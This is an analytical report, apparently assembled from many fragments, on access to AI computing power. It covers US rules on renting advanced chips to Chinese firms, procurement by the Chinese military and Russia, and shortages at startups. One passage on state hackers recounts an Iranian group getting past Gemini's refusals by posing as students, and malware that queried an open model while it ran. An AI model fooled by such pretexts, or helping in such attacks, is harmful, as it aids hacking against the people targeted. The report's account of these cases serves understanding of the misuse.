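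BIS closed part of the gap in October 2023 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could no longer buy such chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. But BIS didn't specify whether chips that another company bought and rented to ByteDance were also "for" ByteDance. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as data centres opened there to sell computing power to China. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, but renting appeared to be legal.

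Efforts to control renting then stalled. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS at the same time warned chip suppliers to treat a rental company's training of models for Chinese customers as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A supplier that investigated and found that the model was only a chatbot could presumably keep supplying the company.

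The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. In May 2026 BIS (2026) repeated that chips for Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence wherever the chips are sent. It added that data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using the chips they had.

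### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud covers about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Each B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, the US measure of chip speed, compared with 15,832 for an H100. The cluster therefore totals about 1.3 billion TPP, equivalent to about 82,000 H100s.

The cluster is roughly the size of the Huawei-based data centre at Horinger, so on paper it could also finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. It has about eight times the computing power of the 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each imported. Renting it at the median posted rate in early November would cost $2.5 billion a year, though a customer this large would pay less.

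On the usual reading of the 2023 rule, the arrangement needed no licence because ByteDance neither bought the chips nor took delivery of them. But BIS now maintains that the phrase "for an entity" always covered cases where a Chinese company was the real purchaser, or was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's claim that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to the Chinese company itself. If ByteDance takes most of the capacity at the site, BIS could argue that the supplier needed a licence from the start.

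BIS wants companies that broke the rule, under its current interpretation, to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and it would be hard to blame a data centre for relying on BIS's own earlier advice.

### The rule of 19 November

The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

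Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the US if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The exporter or the data centre, not the Chinese customer, has to apply for the licence, and BIS decides each case separately.

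An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one system.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. Suppose a Norwegian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for European customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Norway, so the company needs a licence. It would also need one to rent them to a Singaporean firm training a model for the Chinese developer.

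Exporters, including Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips, must obtain the results of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre's operator refuses to share this information or doesn't have it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter can clear up the doubt.

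An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the system must do nothing else. BIS excludes anything that generates new content. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on recommendations, but a cluster that also trained a chatbot would not qualify.

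The rule separately covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there for any purpose, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the US and the exporter files monthly reports. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to another summary in National Law Review (2026). A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries on the list.

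Data centres that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. An application still pending on that date isn't enough, according to the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). BIS confirmed the date and the case-by-case review in guidance on 1 December, according to VOA (2026). ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia is 108 times the threshold, so its future probably depends on that review.

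### What 12 million TPP can train

Because TPP counts the bits in each number as well as the speed, and training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed it allows:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Real jobs typically achieve 40% of the chips' peak speed, which here is 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. At that rate, the chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a 30-day month and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

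It takes at least 758 H100s or 334 B200s to exceed the threshold. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $1.6 million a month, or $20 million a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

A developer that stayed just under the threshold could repeat the training of the larger Evo 2 model in about 12 weeks. In a little over five months, it could match Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025. A training run of GPT-5's estimated size would take seven years. So the rule is strict enough to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models on unlicensed rentals, but it still allows them to train models like those that were competitive in China a year earlier.

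These times cover only the final run. Including experiments, a developer needs four to ten times as much computing, which would turn five months into roughly two to four and a half years. But experiments don't need thousands of linked chips. A developer could run them on several smaller rentals at unconnected sites, each below the threshold, and the rule as written does not appear to prevent this. This would help Chinese developers a lot, because a shortage of chips hurts their experiments most. BIS could respond by notifying individual suppliers that they need a licence for a particular customer, whatever the size of the deal.

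### What Chinese companies can still rent

These examples assume that the chips are ones the rule covers and that nobody has a licence yet.

| Arrangement | Does the supplier or operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Norway for one Chinese developer | No |
| 1,000 H100s in Norway for one Chinese developer | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two Norwegian sites that work as one system, all for one Chinese developer | Yes |
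| 400 H100s for each of two Chinese developers at one Norwegian site | Unclear |
| 5,000 H100s in Norway that only rank videos for ByteDance | No, but the exporter must report them |
| 1,000 H100s in Texas for one Chinese developer | Not under this rule |
| 100 new H100s for a Malaysian company's own use | Yes, because of the destination |

AnJie Broad considers it open whether, at a data centre with more than one Chinese customer, the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes the calculation in terms of what "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a site, which suggests adding them up. If so, the 757 H100s that a site may provide without a licence are a shared allowance, and a small Chinese start-up could lose its rental because a bigger one rents at the same site.

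The Texas example follows from how export law works. National Law Review's article on the rule points out that chips in an American data centre have never left the country, so there is no export to license. A Chinese developer might therefore be able to rent more chips in Texas than in Norway. American providers can still turn Chinese developers away, and BIS's 2025 warning about weapons and military-intelligence use applied to rental companies wherever they were.

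The rule also does not cover chips below the performance limits. Huawei chips are a less attractive alternative abroad because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere "risks violating" US rules.

It is unclear whether the rule covers Chinese universities and government bodies. BIS refers to "companies" in the rule's summary, but in explaining the new control it uses "an entity", which would include a university or a ministry. Most of the law firms describe the customers as companies, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes them as entities located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from the embargoed countries. That description would cover even the Shanghai office of a German manufacturer, which a test based on headquarters would not.

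A cautious data centre operator will probably treat a Chinese university as covered, because the penalty for guessing wrong could be the loss of its chip supply. Few university groups could use or pay for 758 H100s at once, so most would never find out which reading is correct, though a state computing centre might.

### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes how two of China's best-known start-ups are coping. Its sources are anonymous people familiar with the companies.

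Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date and released GLM-5.4 instead, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size. One source said part of the problem was that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The same source thought the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

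Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 might have followed around January 2027, but a source now expects it around the middle of that year. Moonshot estimates internally that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more. The rule might not cut off all of it, because Moonshot could still rent below the threshold and BIS could grant licences to some of its providers.

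The company has already given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information. At the median posted rate for a B200, that sum would rent about 2,100 chips for a year, more than six times the threshold. In that year they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 14 times the estimated training compute of the company's own Kimi K2 Thinking and close to that of GPT-5.

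Moonshot has since stepped up its search for chips in Europe. The threshold is the same there as in Indonesia, so moving doesn't remove the need for a licence. But European data centres can still import new chips for their other customers without a licence, and some may have enough spare capacity for a rental below the threshold. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. One of the Reuters sources said that capacity in China could not make up for what the company would lose abroad.

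### Lost chips and lost answers

Most of the delay so far must have come from something other than the rule, because GLM-5.5 was due in the same month that the rule took effect, and existing providers still have until February to get licences. The only other cause named in the sources is the measures against distillation.

In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both compete with the companies they accuse. Moonshot has denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's design. But one of the Reuters sources said Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

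The computing power used for those 200 million exchanges is worth little. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, a model of Kimi K3's size could write them all in about 30,000 GPU-hours, for $90,000. The developers wanted the quality of Claude's answers, which their own models could not match however many chips they ran on.

A developer that can no longer copy good answers has to find them itself, for example through reinforcement learning, which takes much more compute than copying. The two American measures therefore compound each other, because losing access to Claude increases the number of chips Chinese developers need and the rule reduces the number they can rent.

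Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will have an effect sooner than limits on renting, because they slow the post-training that goes into intermediate releases. Limits on renting will matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. On that view, GLM-5.5 missed its date mainly because of the measures against distillation, and if K4 did not arrive until mid-2027, the main cause would be a shortage of compute.

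The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, who combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen at first, but thinks Chinese companies could end up less vulnerable to American restrictions if they learn to train on Chinese chips.

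### Will the rule hold?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access, but then issued the rule without one. The government was also divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

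The part about new shipments seems the safest, because BIS has long set conditions on exports based on how the buyer will use the goods. The part about chips already abroad is weaker. BIS has to argue that a data centre "transfers" its chips when it gives a Chinese customer a login, although BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale also notes that BIS tells existing providers to get a licence by February without identifying the prohibition that the licence would exempt them from.

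Even if no court intervenes, the effect depends on how many licences BIS grants. The US government cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s earlier in the year, so it could plausibly approve some rentals too. If BIS grants licences generously, much of the rental business could continue, though the US government would know who was renting which chips.

Enforcement will be easiest against the largest deals. A deployment of 36,000 B200s is too big to hide, and an operator of that size will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, which BIS can withhold. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases. A rental of 1,000 H100s through a company with no visible link to China is much harder to spot. The chip seller relies on the data centre's reports, which depend on what the customer discloses. An operator that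 already has all the chips it wants also has less reason to question its customers.

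## Do armed forces, or the governments of Russia, Iran and North Korea, lack compute?

A government needs far more compute to build its own frontier model than to use an existing one. Building one takes something like 32,000 H100s for three months, plus several times that much compute for experiments. A government that wants AI to sort intelligence, guide drones or break into networks can usually take a model that a company has already trained and run it on a few servers. People who warn about chips reaching hostile governments often don't distinguish between these two uses.

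### What the Chinese military asks for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases openly because it wants bids from commercial firms that have never worked for it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

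WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip model. The A100 appears most often, in 177 records, although the US has restricted its export to China since October 2022. The H100 appears in 58.

The PLA typically asks for small amounts of compute. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese open-weight models. Renting 16 H100s would cost about $35,000 a month. Other units wanted to use DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths or coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles.

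Three requests were for at least eight of Nvidia's H20 chips to run DeepSeek-R1, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. The number follows from the model's size. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory (96 each), which is enough for one working copy.

The largest contract that WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. If each node holds eight chips, as AI servers usually do, the cluster has about 3,800 chips. At $116,000 a node, the chips are unlikely to be H100s. Even if they were, the cluster would need more than two years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

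Some military work does need a lot of computing. Probasco and colleagues found projects to map ocean noise and temperature, which helps in finding submarines. Some of these projects needed so much data and calculation that the PLA asked for storage and computing separately.

These records are better evidence of what ordinary units want than of what the PLA has. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether the chips arrived. They also leave out classified purchases, so these counts would miss a large secret cluster.

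### Eight chips for seven months

Universities that do military research buy on the same scale. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes published over six and a half months. C4ADS thinks the true number is higher, because it could count only chips named in the documents.

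The best-documented buyer is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. Baptista (2026) reported in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that the university's management school bought two H200s in October for $123,000. That works out to $61,500 per chip, more than twice the roughly $27,000 assumed for licensed sales in section 5, though the price may have included other equipment.

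Renting was much cheaper. In January the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for about $62,000 each. Each contract covers the use of a server with eight H200s for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the school has the servers to itself, it pays about $1.50 per GPU-hour, which is no more than an H200 seems to have cost elsewhere at the time. Another Chinese university could rent H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour. If chips were very scarce for these buyers, they would be paying more.

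A single server with eight chips could adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or hacking, according to Michael Deng, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*.

The PLA also rents computing power. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan contract between its logistics force and Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing time. At 10 yuan an hour per GPU, that would pay for two million GPU-hours, or about 230 chips running for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the military sends in its jobs, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

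It is less clear whether military-linked universities rent compute abroad. In 2024 Reuters found 11 state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought American technology or cloud services, according to DatacenterDynamics' *State-linked Chinese entities use AWS for access to high-end chips*. VOA reported that one of them, Shenzhen University, paid Amazon's cloud service $27,996 through an intermediary for access to A100 and H100 chips. That sum would rent one H100 for about a year at late-2026 prices. But Shenzhen is not among the seven universities most closely tied to China's defence industry, and the tender didn't specify the project.

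Northwestern Polytechnical is one of the seven, but it rents from Chinese companies, and Baptista found little information about where those companies' servers are. It is therefore plausible but unproven that such universities rent servers abroad. This would be hard to spot, because eight H200s are about a hundredth of what the November 2026 licence rule allows. Other rules may apply to blacklisted buyers, however.

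### First in the queue

Nvidia says the Chinese military doesn't need its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has requested, and that China has enough domestic chips for its forces "with millions to spare" (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, disagrees. He told Bloomberg, in the article The Straits Times carried, that he thinks the PLA asks for Nvidia chips because they are better and because Huawei doesn't make enough of its own.

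Huawei can't fill its existing orders, so Fedasiuk is right that its chips are scarce. But a national shortage mostly hurts low-priority customers, and the Chinese state can put its army first. If the PLA needed 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would be less than 0.4% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese organisations own or rent. A Reuters review published in BusinessWorld found that organisations linked to the PLA were already seeking and using Huawei chips. They probably still ask for Nvidia chips because their software runs on them and a few are easy enough to get.

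Export controls have delayed the PLA. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, told The New York Times that a research institute of the PLA's cyber force had to readvertise some tenders after 2022 because they fell through. He estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt, by lowering its technical requirements and buying through new companies, some of them shells.

The shortage probably affects the PLA more through the models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial developers, not the government, make China's best models, so anything that slows DeepSeek or Alibaba also slows the PLA. On that view, the PLA lacks better models rather than chips, and it shares those companies' lag of roughly six to nine months behind American developers. How much this lag matters depends on how quickly the PLA can turn a model into a working system. Probasco and colleagues note that China's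 defence conglomerates have struggled to develop such technology, which is why the PLA now looks to commercial firms. Engineering is therefore more likely than compute to limit most of the PLA's current projects.

### Russia's chips

Russia is trying to develop its own large models with a tiny fraction of China's compute. The Russian IT group T1 estimates that the country's commercial data centres hold the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s and that companies have about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100.

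| Cluster or stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One server rented by Northwestern Polytechnical | 8 |
| Russia's chips, by T1's estimate | 5,700 |
| A 10^26 FLOP training run lasting three months | 32,000 |
| Huawei-based data centre at Horinger | 81,000 |
| China, including smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million |

T1's estimate is probably too low. CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026) reports that an executive at the server maker Yadro put Russian spending on AI servers in 2025 at about 60 billion roubles ($790 million). At $40,000 per chip, that year's spending would buy nearly 20,000 chips. The real number must be smaller, because another maker, Fplus, put the market at 30 to 40 billion roubles, and smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. Still, Russia could easily have two or three times as many chips as T1 counted.

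If T1's 5,700 H100-equivalents were in one cluster, a training run of GPT-5's estimated size would take 11 months. With three times as many chips, the run would take less than four months, but experiments would stretch the project to between 15 months and just over three years. In fact, the chips are spread among many owners who already use them.

All the AI servers that Russian companies assemble depend on foreign chips. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a server that holds up to 20 Nvidia H200s and that its maker calls Russia's most powerful AI platform. The US bans the export of H200s to Russia, so they have to come through middlemen in other countries. According to industry figures cited in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), these imports fell from thousands of GPU servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery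 times rose from two months to six. Some buyers now hope to rent chips in friendly countries instead.

Sberbank, the state-owned bank that develops Russia's flagship model, GigaChat, wants to buy Chinese chips. But it has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026).

A version of GigaChat that Sberbank published in November 2025 has 702 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. According to the newspaper Kommersant, the bank's head, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and blamed only a lack of computing capacity. He has an obvious interest in that explanation. According to Sokolov, a research centre backed by the Russian government estimated in late 2025 that the country was three to five years behind the US and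 China. Customers seem to prefer foreign models. Kommersant reported that clients of the main Russian cloud platforms used them several times as much in 2026, with demand shifting towards Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

Russia can easily afford to run a Chinese model. Providers rent out H100s and H200s inside the country, and one told Kommersant that a typical client uses two to eight cards. Its clients' average monthly bill for AI work rose 64% in a year to about $30,000, which is a strain for a small company but affordable for a ministry.

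The armed forces need even less compute for the weapons they already use. Sokolov describes a Russian drone that navigates without satellites using an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module for robots. Each drone needs its own module, so Russia has to smuggle in many cheap chips rather than assemble a large cluster. It has smuggled in enough to use AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

### What holds Russia back first

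Russia's main obstacle to getting chips is finding sellers rather than paying them. Russian companies spent almost 75 billion roubles (about $1 billion) on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more than in the previous quarter, according to CNews. Sberbank does not appear short of money either, since it may spend at least 500 billion roubles ($6.6 billion) on a new supercomputer, according to anonymous sources in Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей* (2026). At $40,000 per chip, that would buy 165,000 chips if anyone would sell them and none of the money went on buildings or power.

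Electricity is scarce in Russia too, but the country would probably run out of AI chips first. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* reported that Ukrainian drone attacks in October 2026 hit data centres belonging to Sberbank and Yandex and knocked out 11% of Russia's capacity, with repairs taking up to six months. The Moscow region was due to add only 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, a third of what had been planned. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 66 megawatts could still power about 47,000 of them, though ordinary servers also need that electricity.

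Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames emigration and weak property rights more than hardware. One of his examples is Nebius, the cloud company whose chip prices appear in section 1. The founder of Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and it now supplies computing power to Microsoft. This example supports Kiselev's argument about talent, but it fits Gref's complaint equally well, because the same people can buy Nvidia's chips in the Netherlands.

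Russia's first obstacle to building a frontier model is a shortage of chips, because sanctions prevent even a rich buyer from getting enough. If Russia did get enough chips, its loss of engineers would probably be the next obstacle.

### Whose chips do state hackers use?

Government hackers often use no chips of their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2025 that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, was using malware that used an AI model to generate commands while it ran. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached it through the American company Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials, so someone else probably paid. The model has 32 billion parameters and would have fitted on one rented H100.

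An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, used Google's Gemini to help write malicious software. When Gemini refused, its members pretended to be students working on a university project. They also pasted in a script that contained the address of their control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation. If the group had run even a small model privately, Google would not have seen the script.

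Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Moonshot would charge $450 to run 10,000 such prompts on Kimi K3, assuming each used 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

Other providers have reported similar cases. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.

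AI companies see only their own customers, so these reports can't show how many state hackers run private models. But they do show that hackers from all four countries were willing to let an American company see what they were doing to use a good model. More chips would let these hackers work in private but wouldn't give them a better model. Any of these governments could also afford to run a private model, since running K3 on rented servers costs $40,000 to $80,000 a month.

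### Iran and North Korea

Neither Iran nor North Korea publishes a count of its AI chips, and both must smuggle in advanced ones, so any figure for their stocks would be largely a guess. Any figure for the size of their largest domestic models would be too. It is easier to estimate how much computing power they would need.

A cluster of 32,000 H100s would cost about $1.3 billion at $40,000 per chip and draw about 45 megawatts. Smuggling that many chips to one site unnoticed would be very hard. Either government could probably pay for and hide a thousand chips, which would cost $40 million and draw 1.4 megawatts. That would be enough to repeat the training of the larger Evo 2 model in about two months, or to run about 60 copies of Kimi K3. Both countries can download Chinese open-weight models, so they have little reason to train an ordinary language model on so few chips.

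North Korea has the money to buy compute. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which would pay for 500 million GPU-hours at $3 each. But no legitimate provider may knowingly sell to North Korea, so it would have to buy through a front company. Sanctions are therefore the first obstacle. It would also need engineers who have run large clusters, and few North Koreans have probably had the chance to learn.

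Iran had a larger technology industry to build on. Kiselev writes that local versions of Amazon and Uber grew there in the 2010s, partly because sanctions kept foreign competitors out. Members of the elite then seized the successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. Sanctions keep Iran from buying chips and make it hard to pay foreign suppliers. If sanctions were lifted, Iran could rent a thousand H100s for about $26 million a year, but it would still have to persuade its best engineers to stay.

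## Which startups and research groups are short of compute, and what do public programmes give them?

Many small AI companies and university groups can't get the chips they want, even though they face no sanctions. On 24 April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were moving Nvidia GPUs to their own teams and their biggest customers, leaving smaller firms to compete for the remaining servers at higher prices. Some of these firms were startups funded by Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and other major investors, so lack of money was not the only reason for the shortage.

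### A thousand chips for a year

A customer who wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Microsoft that spring had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). At about $5 an hour, roughly the rental price of a B200 in April, those 8.76 million GPU-hours would cost about $44 million. Microsoft gave priority to the 1,000 or so companies that spent the most on its cloud, and could take servers back from customers who left them idle for a few hours. Its employees expected the waits to continue until at least the end of 2026.

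The minimum order was Microsoft's own rule, but other providers also began to ask for longer commitments. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and started asking smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. By October 2026 cloud providers often wanted as much as 30% up front, and some startups had to find a guarantor, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. A startup renting 64 H100s for three years at $2.35 an hour each, the one-year contract rate in March, would sign a contract worth about $4 million and could owe $1.2 million of it up front.

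The same article mentions a company backed by the startup investor Y Combinator that needed 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. That is about 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $525,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Many funded startups could pay that, but Microsoft's minimum order for Blackwell chips was 50 times as large. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own startups in July 2026, and other investors now reserve chips or guarantee contracts for the companies they back.

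Some of the scarcity comes from hoarding. Exame cites a report by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills, as finding that 95% of the GPU capacity set aside by thousands of organisations was idle. Companies had bought more than they needed because they feared losing access later. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) retells a broker's account of a well-known startup that was reselling spare capacity although it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. If more companies resell their spare capacity, small developers should find it easier to get short rentals.

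Almost everyone in AI wants more compute, so a complaint about it is weak evidence of a shortage on its own. Noam Shazeer, a researcher Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, later told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. A startup that can't find 120 chips for two months is more clearly short of compute, because it can't do its planned work at all.

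### Building on a model or training one

Startups that build products on existing models rarely lack compute at first. If 1,000 users each have one long session with Kimi K3 every day, the tokens cost $18,000 a month. Fine-tuning a small model costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. Free cloud credits usually cover these costs for a young company's first year, according to an Indian investor quoted in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026).

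Companies can run short of compute as they grow. The Indian payments company Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on GPUs it controls, because the cost of a GPU, unlike a token bill, doesn't rise with use. In October 2026 its chief operating officer said the company was short of GPUs and had been told to wait three to six months for more. Companies that lease chips and resell them as a service have had similar trouble, and some have started to buy their own, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

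Startups that train their own models run short of compute much earlier, because they need many linked chips at the same time. Arcee, which develops open models, had secured money and computing capacity from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late. The compute these companies need also costs far more than most budgets allow. Renting the 3 million GPU-hours used to train Kimi K2 Thinking would cost $9 million at late-2026 prices, not counting experiments.

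University groups have the same problem at a smaller scale. In 2024 researchers at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their chips. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s. The sample was small, and dissatisfied academics may have been more likely to respond.

The Brown team also measured what such groups can do with the chips they have, and estimated that four GPUs could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. The original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, so the Brown method would take six times as long but use less than half the GPU-hours. A student who needs ten such runs for a thesis would occupy the four GPUs for half a year.

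An earlier, larger survey found less of a shortage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University questioned more than 400 AI researchers in 2022, and they were more likely to want extra money for people than for compute. The survey predates ChatGPT, which made large language models the centre of the field, so compute probably matters to more researchers now. But a group that studies small models or tests existing ones may still gain more from hiring another researcher than from adding compute.

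### What the programmes give

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to chips and AI services donated by companies. NSF, the government science agency that coordinates it, says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre and is paying $35 million for it over five years, according to Bruch (2026).

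Europe's AI Factories are groups of services built around supercomputers that the European Union and its partner countries own through a joint body, EuroHPC. The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor.

The table compares the main ways to apply. All are free to the users listed.

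| Programme and route | GPU-hours | Who may apply | Review before access | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, Start-Up | Set case by case, for up to 3 months | Researchers at eligible US-based organisations | Online form, with one optional page | Review within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR, Research | Set case by case, for up to 12 months | The same | Two or more expert reviewers | Up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks for set-up |
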